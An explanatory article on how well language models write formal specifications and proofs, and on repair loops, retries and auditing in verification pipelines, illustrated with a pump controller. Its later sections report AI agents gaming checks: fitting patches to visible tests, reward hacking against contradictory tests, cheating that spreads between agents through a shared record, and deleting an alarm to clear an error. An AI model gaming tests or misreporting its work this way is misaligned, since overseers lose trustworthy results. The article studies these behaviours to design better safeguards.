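A specification can be tested before anyone tries to prove that a program meets it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with COINS, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, each with pairs of inputs and outputs. A good specification accepts the correct pairs and rejects the wrong ones, which come from mutants of the reference program.

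One task is to sort the items at every third position of a list and leave the others where they are. For the input [9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 5], the correct output is [5, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 9]. The specification needs three conditions:

- The output contains the same items as the input.
- Items at the other positions haven't moved.
- Items at every third position are in order.

Without the last condition, it would accept the unsorted list. If only the first were missing, it would accept [0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 2, 0], which has the other items in place and the zeros in order but is missing three of the original numbers.

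To show that a specification accepts a pair, a model has to write a proof, which the proof assistant Rocq checks. The model also attempts this proof for wrong pairs, and the specification fails if an attempt succeeds. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best of the six models, passing 28.05% of the tasks. GPT-5 passed 15.24% and Claude 4.5 Opus passed 14.63%.

Much of this difficulty lies in the proofs. There were about 756 correct pairs per task, and a specification failed if the model couldn't find a proof for any one of them. When Yang and colleagues put specifications written by human experts through the same process, only 30.49% passed the test on correct pairs. A failed proof can mean that the specification is wrong or that the model wasn't good enough at proofs, so 28.05% isn't the share of correct specifications. The test on wrong pairs has the opposite weakness, because a specification that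 accepts a wrong pair still passes if the model fails to prove that it does. Yang and colleagues consider successful proofs reliable evidence but failed ones ambiguous. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, January 2026) reported much better results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote contracts and other proof material for 110 Dafny programs, and 98.2% of the programs passed the verifier within eight attempts. Of the contracts, 96.4% were logically equivalent to expert versions. The programs were small and correct, so contracts that copied their behaviour did little harm. The programs also came with tests, which Dafny used in an unusual way.

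When Dafny checks a test, it ignores the code inside the function and uses only the contract, so the test passes if the contract guarantees the expected result. For example, a test might assert that a new pump is on after a reading of 15. The contract above only specifies when the pump must be off, so this test fails even if the code is correct. The failure shows that the contract is missing a rule for when the pump starts.

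A second kind of test catches contracts that guarantee more than the description requires. In one program, a function had to find a value in a list and return its position. The value 3 is at both ends of [3, 2, 1, 3], so either position is correct. One generated contract guaranteed the first position, which the code happened to return. Faria and colleagues added a test asserting that the function returns the first position and marked it "expected to fail". Dafny proved the assertion anyway, which showed that the contract was too strong. Tests like this exposed all four contracts that differed from the experts' versions, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected them.

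### Showing the examples to someone who knows the requirement

Examples are also easier to read than logic, so a domain expert can check them. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) use Alloy, a language for describing how things in a system relate, which can display examples as diagrams. They had GPT-5 write examples that satisfy a requirement and examples that violate it, then ran these against thousands of wrong specifications written by students. With one example of each kind, the examples missed an average of 38.1% of the wrong specifications for a requirement. This fell to 6.43% with five of each. The averages leave out requirements for which GPT-5 wrote any invalid example, so they make the results look somewhat better than they were.

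One requirement was that a professor can't teach colleagues. Many students took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but it was meant to cover only professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 made the same mistake, which accounts for 9 of its 14 examples that contradicted the intended meaning. If the same model had written the specification, its examples would probably not have exposed the error. Cunha and Macedo didn't test how well experts spot such errors, but an expert who saw one professor attending another's course in an example marked as forbidden could object without reading any Alloy.

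For the pump, the owner could look at two short histories. In the first, the tank fills past 90% and then drains to 15%, and the pump stays off, which confirms the trip rule. In the second, the reading drops from 50% to zero within a second and the pump runs, which might lead the owner to ask about failed sensors, a case the requirement doesn't cover.

### Comparing two formalisations

If no expert is available, a pipeline can have a model write the specification several times and let a solver compare the versions, as Hall and Eiers did. Choosing a version by majority vote is risky for the same reason as with programs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a function had to return the last position at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 specifications, 5 were correct and 8 shared an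 error that always allowed −1 as an answer, so the vote chose a wrong specification.

Dai and colleagues try to make shared errors less likely by having the model write the specification in two specially built languages. They collect several draft specifications, cut them into fragments and use the fragments as the vocabulary of the two small languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that each draft has a different structure in each language, so the model can't just swap one set of words for another. The model writes the two versions separately, and the pipeline accepts the specification only if the solver proves them equivalent.

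Accepted specifications that hadn't wrongly rejected correct behaviour caught 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks. The strongest alternative caught 92.8%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the figures were 96.2% and 78.3%.

However, the method leaves most tasks without an accepted specification. It accepted one for 29.81% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 8.76% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while majority voting accepted one for 73.27% and 48.77%. But the drafts contained a correct specification for only 39.17% and 12.97% of the tasks, so voting must often have accepted wrong ones.

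Only 44% to 69% of the accepted specifications, depending on the model and benchmark, allowed every correct example and rejected every buggy program. Using two languages reduced shared errors only modestly. When two HumanEval+ specifications in different languages were both wrong, they had the same meaning 21.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% when both were in the same language.

Here too, disagreement can reveal an unclear requirement. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, and didn't say what should happen if the word is empty. Most specifications in one language required "true" and most in the other required "false". Dai and colleagues would probably have missed this if they had used only one language, because one reading dominated in each. Two formalisations of the pump's requirement might disagree about whether a reset works while the tank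 is still above 90%.

### A verified file compressor

The best-known recent example of a proved program written by AI is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main ones says that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break a program proved correct in Lean. The method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. The blog's author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the fuzzing wouldn't stop looking for bugs on seeing that the code had been proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing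 105,823,818 runs.

They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is impressive because such errors have troubled C versions of zlib for decades. They did find two other bugs, both of which begin with the ZIP header field for the compressed data's size, which an attacker can set to any number.

The first bug was a crash in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader. The data size recorded in a 156-byte file was several exabytes, and the program tried to reserve that much memory. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. Nobody had proved any theorems about the archive reader.

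The second was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and tries to read practically unlimited data into them. This is the same kind of overflow as in the tank alarm. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

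The theorem has a more basic limit that fuzzing for crashes wouldn't reveal. It would be true even if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, or if both misread the file format in the same way. In the second case, lean-zip could read its own files but other programs couldn't. The theorem also doesn't cover files made by other programs, including malicious files.

A user who exchanges files with other software therefore needs more than the round-trip theorem. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* lists further proofs about the DEFLATE format, the Huffman codes it uses and the CRC32 checksum, but the round-trip theorem is the only one it quotes. Whether the other proofs show that the software conforms to the format depends on exactly which theorems were proved. A suitable theorem would compare the decompressor with a formal version of the published format, and someone would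 still have to check that version against the published text.

The theorems proved about ImperialViolet's decoder are strong and come close to settling whether it is correct, but they do not settle it. The decoder reads Zstandard, a newer compression format, using a table in which each row contains a symbol and the information needed to find the next row. The models proved that the table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of rows, and that every next row exists. They also proved that, for each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of the symbol's rows leads there. These statements hold for every table the function builds, while the format's official document supplies only three sample tables.

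But if the function swapped two rows, all four statements would still be true, even though the decoder would misread standard files. The three sample tables could catch this error, and ImperialViolet kept them as ordinary tests.

### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base is everything that a proof relies on without proving it. For a Lean program, it includes the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof. A bug in the kernel could make a false theorem pass. Bugs in the other three normally affect only what the program does when it runs, but Lean has a feature that lets a proof rely on the compiler too.

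The feature, `native_decide`, runs compiled code and accepts the result as a step in the proof. It is much faster than working through the logical definitions, and it is safe as long as the compiled code and the definitions agree. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) reports a case where they disagreed, in a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely high position, the function's definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

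Lean could therefore prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, compared with 13 million lines for Anthropic's genuine proof. The kernel was not at fault, and the Lean team fixed the mismatch within five days. Stable versions up to 4.33.1 have the problem.

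The command `#print axioms` reveals the trick by listing the unproved assumptions behind a theorem. For the false proof, it listed three standard axioms of Lean's logic and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name. A pipeline can run this command on every theorem and reject any that depends on an axiom outside an approved list. Trail of Bits also recommends checking proofs with a second, independently written kernel. Dafny's `assume` statement is a similar loophole because it adds a claim without proof, so Faria and colleagues told their models not to use it.

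The list of axioms would not have revealed the overflow in lean-zip's runtime, because the runtime is not part of the proof's logic. It also would not show that a board uses 16-bit integers or that a sensor has failed, so even a pump program that has been proved correct still has to be tested on the real controller.

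## Handling rejected outputs: repair, retries and gaming of the checks

When a check rejects an output, the pipeline can stop, ask a person, sample a fresh output, or return the error to the model. The faults in the pump example call for different responses. The stop level of "80%" can go back to the model, because the error message contains everything needed to correct it. Sending back the alarm on the missing sensor LT2 is riskier, because the model can clear the error by deleting the alarm or naming LT1 instead, and only the plant's staff know whether they want the alarm. The owner has to decide what the pump should do when its sensor fails, since retries can't settle that.

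Sometimes a check rejects a correct output. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer questions from Eurostat data. In a first run, the scoring rejected correct rankings because they labelled countries "geo" instead of "code". It also required units in a particular form, and the prompt stated neither rule. When Necula added both rules to the prompt and repeated the run, the score of the version with a repair loop rose by 23.4 points.

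Retrying a correct output can also break it. *Detection Is Not Enough* gives the condition under which retries pay, here in slightly simplified form. Suppose a check flags N outputs, of which a share π are wrong. A retry corrects a share R of the wrong ones and breaks a share D of the right ones, so the number of correct outputs changes by

N × (πR − (1 − π)D)

If a check flags 100 outputs, 60 of them wrong, and retries correct 30% of the wrong ones but make half of the right ones wrong, the pipeline gains 18 correct outputs and loses 20. In the *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) experiment, replacing every flagged answer added only 8 correct answers across 1,319 questions, which could easily be chance.

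### A repair loop, step by step

Spring AI's *Schema Validation & Self-Correction*, part of the documentation for a Java library, describes a typical repair loop:

1. The model returns its output.
2. The library validates the output against the schema.
3. If the output passes, the program receives the data.
4. If it fails, the library adds the validation error to the prompt and calls the model again, up to three attempts by default.

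For the pump, the second prompt would include `'80%' is not of type 'integer'`, and the model would probably return 80.

Repair loops work best on errors whose message identifies the problem. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four repair attempts on short Python tasks. On the HumanEval tasks, the models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of cases where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found the same pattern on harder problems in Python and Java. Arimbur counted a program as fixed when it passed the same tests that had produced the error messages, so some fixes may be wrong on other inputs.

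It's less clear how much the error message adds beyond the extra attempt itself. Necula compared two versions of the Eurostat system, each with up to three attempts. After a failure, one sent the model an error report, while the other repeated the original request. Both got 69 of 90 answers exactly right, compared with 46 for a single attempt. The failures were crashes, forbidden code and badly formatted output, and many of the single-attempt failures came from one forbidden import, which a fresh sample could easily leave out. About one in five of the programs that ran still gave a wrong answer, because the loop didn't check the statistics themselves.

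*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) found that a plain retry fixed 29.8% of 181 failures on real bugs in Python projects, for about two cents each. The results were too uncertain to show whether giving the agent a record of its failure helped.

Arimbur's results favour repair for stronger models. Llama 3.3 70B reached 93.3% with repairs and 90.9% with five independent samples, which used over twice as many tokens. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with independent samples, reaching 79.9% compared with 76.8% with repairs. The two methods used different randomness settings, so the error messages used in repair may not explain the whole difference.

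### The same information before and after a failure

*Executable but Wrong* (Ding, 2026) studied programs in Strudel, a language for writing music in a web browser. The requests included requirements that software can check, such as tempo, drum timing and the number of bass notes. Of 4,000 programs, 81% compiled but only 16% met every requirement. One program played every kick drum an eighth of a cycle late.

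Ding took 600 failing programs and gave a model three chances to repair each one. One version of the repair loop gave only a general failure message. The other identified the broken requirement, the event that broke it, the expected value, the responsible code, and the requirements the program already met. The detailed feedback raised the share of repaired programs from 5.2% to 16.0% with GLM-5.2 and from 4.3% to 19.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In both versions, 142 of the programs were impossible to repair because their specifications named tracks the system didn't recognise, so the rates would probably have been higher without this problem.

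Giving models the structured requirements before they wrote anything had the opposite effect. Across four models, 23.2% of programs met every requirement on the first attempt when the model saw only the request, compared with 18.7% when it also saw a correct structured version of the same requirements. Ding suggests that the models had to reconcile two descriptions of the same thing, but didn't test that explanation. The requests already stated the requirements in full, so a specification may still help when the request is vague.

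The difference may arise because running the program produces new information. The structured version only repeats the request before a failure, but afterwards it lets the checker report which beat is late and by how much. No single detail seems to account for the benefit, though. In a separate test with one repair attempt, adding only the offending event or only its location in the code made no measurable difference.

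Ding's loop also reruns every check after each repair, and the model can't end the loop by declaring success. Otherwise, a repair could fix the drums and break the bass unnoticed. Simple faults may not need a model. When the loop tried fixed rules before calling the model, it repaired 1,094 of 1,200 programs with 318 model calls, compared with 1,025 programs and 1,493 calls for the model alone. Ding had planted most of those faults, which favors fixed rules.

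### Why retries can raise the escape rate

Suppose half of a pipeline's tasks are easy and half are hard. The model gets 60% of its attempts right on the easy tasks and 10% on the hard ones. The check accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, the first attempt gives:

| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
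| Easy | 570 | 80 | 12% |
| Hard | 95 | 180 | 65% |
| Both | 665 | 260 | 28% |

If the pipeline stops there, 28% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If it instead samples again after every rejection until the check accepts something, every task yields an output, and 39% of the outputs are wrong, the average of 12% and 65%.

Most of the easy tasks leave the retry loop early, so 81% of the tasks that remain after two rejections are hard. The check itself is no worse on later attempts.

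| Accepted on attempt | Outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 925 | 260 | 28% |
| 2 | 427 | 159 | 37% |
| 3 | 224 | 104 | 47% |
| 4 or later | 424 | 255 | 60% |
| Total | 2,000 | 778 | 39% |

In the escape-rate formula, w, the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, rises with every round. Retries increase the number of correct outputs from 665 to 1,222 but also add 518 wrong ones, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong output does as much harm as a right one does good, the pipeline should stop after three attempts, because 54% of the outputs accepted on the fourth are wrong. If a wrong output does twice as much harm, a single attempt is best, and if it does three times as much, the pipeline shouldn't use this model and check at all.

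*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) analysed a similar model with easy and hard tasks. Its central point was that resampling can raise accuracy only up to a ceiling. In the example above, the ceiling is 61%, the share of tasks with a correct output once the check has accepted an output for every task. A stronger model that got 65% right on its first attempt would beat that without any check, however many attempts the weaker model made.

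They also generated 200 programs per task with models such as Llama 3.1, using HumanEval's ordinary tests as the check and a larger test suite to find the errors those tests missed. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. Their figures come from models that are now old, but the ceiling applies to any model with an imperfect check.

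A small number of retries does little damage if the check rarely accepts wrong outputs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that with up to N attempts, false acceptances reduce the share of tasks solved by at most N times the check's average false-acceptance rate. With three attempts and a rate of 1%, the reduction is at most 3 percentage points. At the 20% rate in the example, the limit is 60 points, which guarantees very little.

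Adding a second check with the same accuracy would lower the final share of wrong outputs from 39% to 16% and raise the average number of attempts per task from 2.6 to 4.9, if the two checks made independent mistakes. But *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that repeated checks can help much less when some wrong outputs are more likely than others to pass. Asking the same judge twice therefore isn't equivalent to adding a new check.

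In practice too, answers accepted after more attempts are less reliable. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts reviewed mathematical answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. They judged 28% wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. Two language models that reviewed answers from the last group judged only 24% and 13% wrong, so model judges would have missed many of the errors.

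### When attempts aren't independent

A model's attempts at the same task are often similar, but the calculation assumes they are independent, each with the same chance of being right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when coding agents reliably produced wrong patches for a task, a model's five patches were nearly identical. If a test rejects one of these patches, it will probably reject the rest, so blind retries waste money without raising the escape rate much.

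Informative feedback also breaks the assumption, and it can help or hurt. If an error message raises the chance of a right answer on a hard task from 10% to 50%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 65% to 17%. But if the message only helps the model satisfy the check, so that the check accepts 50% of wrong answers instead of 20%, that share rises from 65% to 83%.

### Fitting the visible tests

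A repair can satisfy a test without correcting the underlying fault. For example, one test checks that a pump stays off after it trips, and its last three readings are 92%, 60% and 15%. Suppose the model is told that its code failed this test, and it adds a rule that keeps the pump off for ten calls after a reading reaches 90%. The test ends two calls after the trip, so the new code passes. In the plant, the ten calls are over within seconds, and the pump can then restart without a reset.

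This is called test overfitting. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured it on 449 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test, using the same language model. If the patch failed, the model received the test and the execution logs and revised the patch, or sometimes the test, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the developers' own tests, which the model hadn't seen.

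| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test without revision | 229 | 176 |
| Of those, failed the developers' tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of those, failed the developers' tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| Failed the developers' tests, all passing patches | 25.5% | 35.9% |

Ahmed and colleagues call all these failures overfitting, but the model wrote the first group of patches without seeing the test, so it can't have fitted them to it. Weak tests or a shared misreading of the issue are more likely causes. The rate was probably much higher after revision because some patches were fitted to the test and because the issues that reached the loop were already harder. Twenty-two patches per model are too few to separate these effects.

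With Claude, the loop produced eight correct patches. One was for an issue that already had a correct patch, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five. Hiding the test and reporting only whether the patch passed didn't prevent wrong patches from passing. Of the 18 Claude patches that then passed after revision, 13 failed the developers' tests. The model can still keep changing a patch until it passes.

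More rounds don't reliably help on larger programs either. Zhao and colleagues found that their agents had lower pass rates on hidden tests than on visible ones, and that the gap tended to grow with program size, though size predicted it only roughly. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines. The gap didn't disappear as agents took more steps, and the worst cases often became worse.

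### Deliberate exploitation of checks

Agents also sometimes pass a check in ways their instructions forbid, which is called reward hacking. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by changing tests to contradict the written specification. The researchers instructed the agents to follow the specification and stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass meant the agent had broken the rules. On one set of realistic tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time.

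Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. In a simpler set of tasks, the wording of the instructions had a much larger effect, with GPT-5's cheating rate falling from 92% to 1% under the strictest prompt.

Developers seldom write tests that contradict a specification on purpose, but when a real test suite contains a wrong test, a loop that retries until every test passes will accept only programs that reproduce the mistake or bypass the test.

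Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on problems with one faulty test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

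Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. A reviewing agent approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass. How the record labelled the cheat also had a large effect. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and behaviour varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The percentages also apply only to tasks where honest work can't pass, so they aren't estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary pipelines.

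### Setting up the loop

A cap of two or three repairs is a reasonable starting point. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two repairs produced 76 to 95% of the improvement from four. The right cap depends on how serious an error would be. A team can estimate the cap from past tasks by counting how many of the outputs accepted on each attempt were right.

The model should also be able to stop early and flag the task for a person. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less, so the option is worth testing with the model in use. For the pump, a flag could also show that a test of the reset checks for something that isn't in the requirement.

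A pipeline should show the model some tests and hide the rest until the loop has finished. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. The hidden tests should differ from the visible ones in more than their numeric values. For the pump, a hidden test could wait a thousand calls between the trip and the low reading, which would expose the ten-call block. If the pipeline tells the model that a hidden test failed, that test is no longer hidden, and the next version needs new hidden tests.

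The agent shouldn't be able to change the tests it can see. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, read-only access to the tests preserved most of the agents' ordinary performance, though it didn't stop every kind of cheating. The pipeline should also run the final tests from its own copy, stored where the agent can't change it.

When several agents share a record, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Starting the next task in a new session may also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 39% of fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes. The rate for agents with no such history was about 32% in both experiments. Vaid hasn't tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

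The log should record the number of attempts, which check rejected each one, and what the model changed in response. In the example with easy and hard tasks, a log without attempt numbers would mix outputs that have a 28% chance of being wrong with outputs that have a 60% chance. The changes should be recorded because an engineer should know if the pump's specification passed after the model deleted an alarm.

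If the pipeline records the attempt on which each output was accepted, it can apply slower or stricter checks to outputs that took several attempts. A pump program accepted on its first attempt might go through the standard simulation, while one accepted on its third might also have to pass the open-valve and failed-sensor scenarios at several inflow rates. These extra checks should stay outside the repair loop, because feeding their error messages back to the model would make them visible tests too.

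## Measuring what escapes, and placing human review

A pipeline's log doesn't show which wrong outputs the gate accepted, so a team has to estimate the escape rate. It can have experts audit a random sample of accepted outputs, or plant known faults and count how many the gate catches.

### Auditing a random sample

The auditors check a random sample of the outputs the gate accepted, comparing each with the requirement. If the escape rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is e, the chance that n random ones are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 4.9%. If the auditors find nothing wrong in 300 outputs, the team can say with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below about 1%.

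For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. By this rule, showing that the escape rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits without an error. At 20 minutes per audit, that is 1,000 hours of expert time, compared with 100 hours for 300 audits.

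Each error the auditors find raises the limit:

| Wrong outputs found | 95% limit after 300 audits | 95% limit after 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

These limits assume that auditors recognise every wrong output. If they notice only half, finding no errors in 300 audits supports a limit of 2% rather than 1%. Auditors who read only the requirement would all miss fault 5, so at least one auditor should know the plant.

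Auditors can also reject correct work. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs, a sample of 300 will contain about three false alarms, which is as many rejections as a real escape rate of 1% would produce. An auditor should therefore back up each rejection with an input on which the program does the wrong thing or the clause that the output breaks.

Auditors have to judge outputs independently of the verifier that accepted them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) examined systems in which a cheap verifier decides which answers to accept and which to send to a more expensive model. The dashboard showed a steady 3% error rate while the true rate in the delivered answers reached 32%, because the dashboard's figures came from the verifier. The paper also argues, from theory, that training a model on the answers its verifier accepted reinforces the errors that the verifier misses.

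### Planting known faults

Engineers can plant faults to measure the gate itself rather than its output. If an engineer feeds in 200 outputs that are known to be wrong and the gate accepts 20 of them, its false-acceptance rate, a, is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 15%. The engineer has to tag the planted outputs so that a later step removes any that get through.

To get from there to the escape rate, the team also needs w, the share of wrong outputs before the gate. It can work this out from the share of all outputs that the gate refuses, q, and the share of correct outputs that it refuses, r, which it can measure by running the gate on outputs known to be correct. The refusals consist of wrong outputs that the gate caught and correct ones that it refused by mistake:

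q = w(1 − a) + (1 − w)r, and therefore w = (q − r) / (1 − a − r)

The gate in the first section refused 1,080 of 10,000 outputs, so q is 0.108. With a = 0.1 and r = 0.02, w = 0.088 / 0.88 = 10%. The escape rate is wa / (1 − q), or 1.1%. This matches the earlier table, and calculating it required no audit of accepted outputs.

The weak point is a, because planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested this on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Twelve language models reviewed faulty versions of the same 42 designs. They missed 28 of 504 real faults, which other language models had made, but only 9 of 504 faults made by changing a single operator in correct code. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator may stand out, whereas a model's mistake sits in code that the model generated to look right.

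The real faults were about three times as likely to get through. If the same were true of the gate above, a would be 30% instead of 10%. With the same refusals, w would then be 13% and the escape rate 4.4%, four times the first estimate. The factor of three comes from model reviewers and one kind of code, so a team shouldn't use it as a general correction, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of faults.

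The best faults to plant are probably wrong outputs that the same pipeline produced in the past, especially those that escaped. If there are too few, a model can write more. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of planting faults in the cloud software OpenStack, lists what to check for each fault. The altered code should be valid and deployable, stay within the intended part of the program, run during the test, and have an observable effect. According to the paper, a model may replace too much of the original code or make several changes at once, and its faults aren't necessarily representative of real ones.

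Someone also has to confirm that each planted fault is real. In Mahmud's first set of 120 designs, six "buggy" modules behaved exactly like the correct ones and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the faults the reviewers seemed to miss, so Mahmud removed them before calculating the main results.

Planting faults also can't measure how a gate handles a kind of fault that nobody has thought of. No engineer would have planted fault 5 before anyone considered failed sensors. An audit can find such a fault by chance, so a team should use both methods.

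### When the estimate lapses

An escape rate describes one combination of model, prompt, checks and tasks. A new model or prompt may lead to fewer but different mistakes, which the existing checks may miss more often.

A change in the task mix also alters the rate, as the first section showed. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, the overall rate rises from 1.45% to 3.7% when the hard tasks' share of accepted outputs grows from 5% to 30%. A team that recorded its audit results by task type can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix without new audits, but a new model requires new audits.

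Frequent model changes also limit how low an error rate a team can demonstrate. A team that audits 10 outputs a week and changes its model every 13 weeks collects 130 audits per model. Even if all 130 outputs are correct, they support an upper limit on the error rate no lower than 2.3%.

### Adding a second check

Suppose 100 wrong outputs have passed the first check, as in the earlier example with 8,820 correct ones. A second check catches 90% of wrong outputs in general and refuses 2% of correct ones. Its benefit depends on how well it does on these particular 100:

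| The second check | Wrong outputs left | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misses faults independently of the first | 10 | 0.1% |
| Catches only half of the faults that the first missed | 50 | 0.6% |
| Has the same blind spots as the first | 100 | 1.1% |

In the last row, the second check's only effect is to remove 176 correct outputs. Its overall catch rate is 90% in all three rows, so a team can't tell from that figure which row it is in.

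More checks of the same kind don't solve the problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong output its own probability of passing any one check. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 wrong outputs always pass and the other 950 each have a 5.3% chance. About 100 pass the first check, 53 pass the second and 50 pass the third. If the checks missed faults independently, the numbers would be 100, 10 and 1. No number of similar checks will catch the 50 that always pass. The model leaves out differences between checks, so a check that works in another way could still catch some of them.

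To find which row applies, an engineer can run the second check on the planted faults that the first one missed. A precise estimate requires many planted faults. If the first check missed 20 out of 200 and the second catches 10 of those 20, the 95% interval for the second check's catch rate on such faults is 27% to 73%.

Checks that share some blind spots can still be worth having, since letting through 50 wrong outputs is much better than letting through 100. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson's experiment cast doubt on the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, but later work by Les Hatton showed that running several versions could still make a system significantly more reliable. For the pump, simulating a failed sensor would probably add more than having another model read the code, because the simulation draws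 on different information.

### Letting the pipeline abstain

A pipeline can also lower its escape rate by withholding the outputs with the lowest confidence. In selective generation, the system returns either the model's program or "I don't know", and a statistical procedure sets the confidence threshold to limit the share of returned programs that are wrong.

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, do this for code in four steps:

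1. They collect a calibration set of tasks with reference solutions and have the model write a program for each.
2. A fuzzing tool runs each reference solution on many generated inputs, which gives pairs of inputs and correct outputs to use as tests.
3. They give each program a confidence score, by default the average log-probability of its tokens.
4. They look for the lowest score threshold at which, allowing for chance, the share of wrong programs above it stays within the target.

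With the default settings, the procedure guarantees with 90% confidence that at most 30% of the returned programs are wrong. If no threshold meets that target, it instead reports the lowest limit it can support. On a set of Python problems, 43% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong, compared with 22% of those the system returned. The system answered about a third of the tasks and withheld a little over half of the correct programs.

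The guarantee assumes that new tasks are independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. It covers the average over returned programs, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular program is right. The default definition of "correct" is also loose, requiring only that a program would pass at least 65% of the generated tests, so a pump program that failed on 30% of inputs would qualify. A pipeline would need a much higher threshold, and it would probably have to withhold more programs to meet the same target.

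Some withholding is unavoidable, however good the score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share w of the outputs is wrong and the target is t, the system has to withhold at least

(w − t) / (1 − t)

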